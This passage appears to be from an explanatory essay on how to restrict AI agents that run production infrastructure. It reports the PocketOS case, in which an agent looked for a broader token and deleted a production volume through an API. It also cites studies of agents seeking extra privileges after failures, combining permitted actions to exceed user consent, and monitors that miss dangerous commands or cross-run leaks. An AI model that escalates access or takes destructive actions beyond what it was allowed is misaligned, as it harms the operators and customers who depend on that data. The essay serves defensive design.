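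| Delayed deletion | PocketOS can cancel the deletion for 48 hours |
| Recent backup that the token can't delete | PocketOS loses the volume but can restore the data |

Google gives its agents identities separate from those of people, partly so that systems can reserve some actions for humans. Railway now has a command that deletes files from a volume but won't run when an AI agent invokes it. But such a limit has to cover every route to the same action. A check in the command-line tool wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent, which sent its request directly to Railway's API.

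Narrow credentials matter because agents tend to look for more access when something fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a tool with more privileges when one with fewer was sufficient. This became much more common after a tool failed. The PocketOS agent's search for a token fits that pattern.

Limiting a token's scope helps only if the limit blocks the dangerous action, though. Abdelwahab lists Railway tokens that cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and customers can limit a project token to one environment. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But PocketOS had created its token to manage its web domains. If those domains were in production, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion, because these scopes restrict where a token works rather than which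 actions it permits. Crane asks for tokens that companies can also restrict by operation.

A rate limit is more useful when a mistake consists of many actions. Atlassian's engineers identified the faulty script 75 minutes after it started running. If the script had been limited to one site per minute, it would have deleted about 75 sites by then instead of 883.

Delayed deletion helps with a single mistake, whether a person or an agent makes it. The customer in *Postgress volume lost* had two volumes attached at the same location and deleted the wrong one through the interface that PocketOS's agent later used. Railway later added a 48-hour delay to deletions through that interface, including deletions of backups.

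Even so, a delay on one command may not cover a similar one. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported losing a database after replacing its volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that if they had wiped the volume instead, there was "no path forward". Both commands destroy the same data, so a team should apply the delay to every command that destroys data.

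Backups have the same weakness. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends copying the database elsewhere on a schedule. The guide's example stores the copies in a bucket in the same Railway project, but the guide also allows storing them with another company. That would be safer, because a token for the whole Railway account might also give access to the bucket.

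Some backup services can stop everyone from deleting backups. AWS offers a locked vault for this. Once its grace period has passed, even the account's root user can't delete a backup before its retention period ends. The backup also has to be recent. If the shop copies its database every day at 03:00 and loses it at 15:00, it loses 12 hours of orders, or 14,400 orders at 20 a minute. A continuous log of changes would reduce that loss, provided the shop also stores the log where the agent can't change or delete it.

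### What a fixed catalogue costs

The more tightly a catalogue restricts an agent, the fewer unexpected problems the agent can solve. In Takayama's test, for example, AWS's agent couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because the operation wasn't on its list.

*L3M* (2026) measured how restricting an agent's tools affects its performance on Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks. The agent solved 41.7 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had a general command shell, but only 27 percent, about a third fewer, when it was limited to a set of "tame" tools.

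L3M also tested a less restrictive approach, in which the agent kept its shell but a model reviewed each command. Success rates hardly changed, but the median review took 8.6 seconds. This approach lets the agent improvise more, but a reviewing model can make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewing model missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in its test, whereas an agent whose only route to production has no delete function can't delete anything there.

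A catalogue can even improve repairs if it suits the faults. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested agents on five kinds of fault in a small social network application. One version could run any command. Another could only restart a service, drain it, shift traffic, limit requests or restore an earlier configuration. The third, called GuardedAct, simulated these actions first and passed risky ones to a person:

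| Version | Trials that recovered | Healthy services harmed | Actions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any command | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Five permitted actions | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The five actions fit the five faults well, which probably explains why the restriction helped here but hurt on Terminal-Bench. The 500 trials covered only those five faults, 100 times each, so they provide little evidence about other faults.

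GuardedAct decides whether to ask a person by calculating a rollback confidence:

`RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)`

B is the harm the simulation predicts, weighted by traffic. B_max is the largest B among the actions the agent is considering, and r rates how easily the team can reverse the action, from 0 to 1. GuardedAct acts alone if RC reaches a threshold, normally 0.6.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12 percent to below 2 percent, but it also lowered recovery from 94 to 65 percent and raised the share of actions passed to people from 5 to 80 percent. The direction of these changes is plausible, but the exact figures may be unreliable. Cai and colleagues also report that removing the threshold check lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with recovery being highest at 0.3, the loosest setting.

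The formula itself has two weaknesses. First, an action's RC can change because of what else the agent suggests. A restart has an r of 0.1, so if its predicted harm is half the maximum, its RC is 0.55 and a person must approve it. If the agent then suggests another action with twice the previous maximum predicted harm, the restart's RC rises to 0.775 and GuardedAct runs it automatically, although nothing about the restart has changed. Second, if the simulation predicts no harm, RC is 1 even for an action that can't be reversed. Deleting the shop's forgotten volume would have an RC of 1 if deletion were one of GuardedAct's five actions, which it isn't.

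A team can keep much of an agent's flexibility by restricting only the changes it makes. The agent could still improvise the whole investigation and choose among the permitted repairs.

### Four permitted repairs

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, built and tested a Kubernetes system based on this principle. A language model or a set of fixed rules reads a summary of the fault and proposes one of four actions: add one copy of a program, raise a program's processor allowance by up to 0.1 of a core, move one copy off a crowded machine, or restore an earlier version.

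Separate code then checks that the proposal has the right format, stays within these caps and doesn't name a protected target. It also checks the current quota, how many other repairs are running, and whether enough copies would remain after a move. The system saves the old state before it adds a copy or changes a processor allowance, and restores that state if the program's components stop being ready. It doesn't automatically reverse the other two actions.

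ARBITER restored the earlier version in all ten tests with a faulty release, in about 80 seconds on average. Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaler either added more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. However, fixed rules rather than a language model chose ARBITER's actions in these tests. In all five runs of a separate live test, a language model, Claude Sonnet, correctly acted on a service behind the one that appeared slow. Even so, the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 4.39 seconds in the median run, compared with 3.12 seconds under the autoscaler and 2.39 seconds with ARBITER's fixed rules.

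The checks accepted 77 of 78 recorded model proposals and rejected one to add three copies. They also rejected all eleven deliberately bad inputs, including a command to delete a whole section of the cluster. These results are good evidence that the caps work as written, but not that the 77 accepted proposals were good repairs. Every live action also went through an approval step, where the test program approved whatever had passed the checks. The study therefore tested neither ARBITER's fully automatic mode nor whether a human approver would have caught anything more.

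### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A cap on the size of each action doesn't limit the total change. An agent allowed to add one copy of a program at a time could add 50 copies in 50 permitted steps unless another rule, such as a quota, stops it.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a live agent that could exceed what a user had consented to by combining permitted actions. It did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action suited the task made no measurable difference, while one that checked the combination of actions prevented every violation.

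They also prove that some violations don't show up in a single run at all. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, even though each offer looks harmless. The rule compares two runs, t and t′:

`low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))`

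Here, low is the request and other ordinary inputs, D(hi) is the private information the assistant may use, and α(obs) is the relevant part of what it discloses. If two runs have the same low and D(hi), they must also have the same α(obs). Any run satisfies this rule when compared with itself, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run.

Damage to infrastructure is usually easier to detect, because a deleted volume or an overloaded database shows up in a single run. The gateway mainly needs a record of what the agent has already done. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy software normally evaluates each request without such a record. The proposed alternative can also change a request, pause the agent or narrow its permissions, rather than only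 allow or refuse the request. Its core made each decision in under ten microseconds, but Tallam hasn't tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

The gateway's limits also have to depend on the environment it is running in. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, note that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. *SABER* judges agents by the state of a project after a whole series of actions, and even the best of 13 models had a harmful violation rate above 54 percent. Many of the tasks contain planted traps, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work. *InfraBench* (2026) found that checking the final state and reading the action log reveal different risks, so a final-state check doesn't replace the log.

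### The limits on changes A, B and C

In change A, the agent raises connection limits. A cap of ten extra connections per server would still let it change all 200 servers and exceed the database's limit of 3,000. A better rule would refuse any edit that takes the total above 2,800, leaving some connections for maintenance. The agent could then change 80 servers, and the gateway would refuse the 81st. Someone still has to put the database's limit into the rule, but the database's owner can do that once, without having to foresee that an agent might raise connection limits during a payment failure.

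For change B, the catalogue should leave out deletion, wiping, formatting and any other way to destroy a volume's data. A delay of more than a month would also protect the accounting job, but the volume might count towards the storage quota until the delay ended. The agent would then have to do without its detailed logs or ask an engineer for more space, but either would be much less serious than losing the accounts.

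Change C needs a limit that varies with traffic. Suppose the gateway lets the agent take servers out of use only if the rest would run at no more than 90 percent of capacity. When the 200 servers are at 70 percent, the agent may remove up to 44, so the gateway allows its request to remove 40. At 85 percent, the agent may remove only 11. To apply this limit, the gateway needs a list of the servers the agent wants to remove. The catalogue should therefore offer an action for moving traffic away from named servers instead of letting the agent rewrite the routing rule freely, even though this rules out some repairs that nobody anticipated.

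If the router also restores the old rule when no one confirms the new one in time, a separate program, not the agent, should check whether payments have recovered before confirming the new rule.
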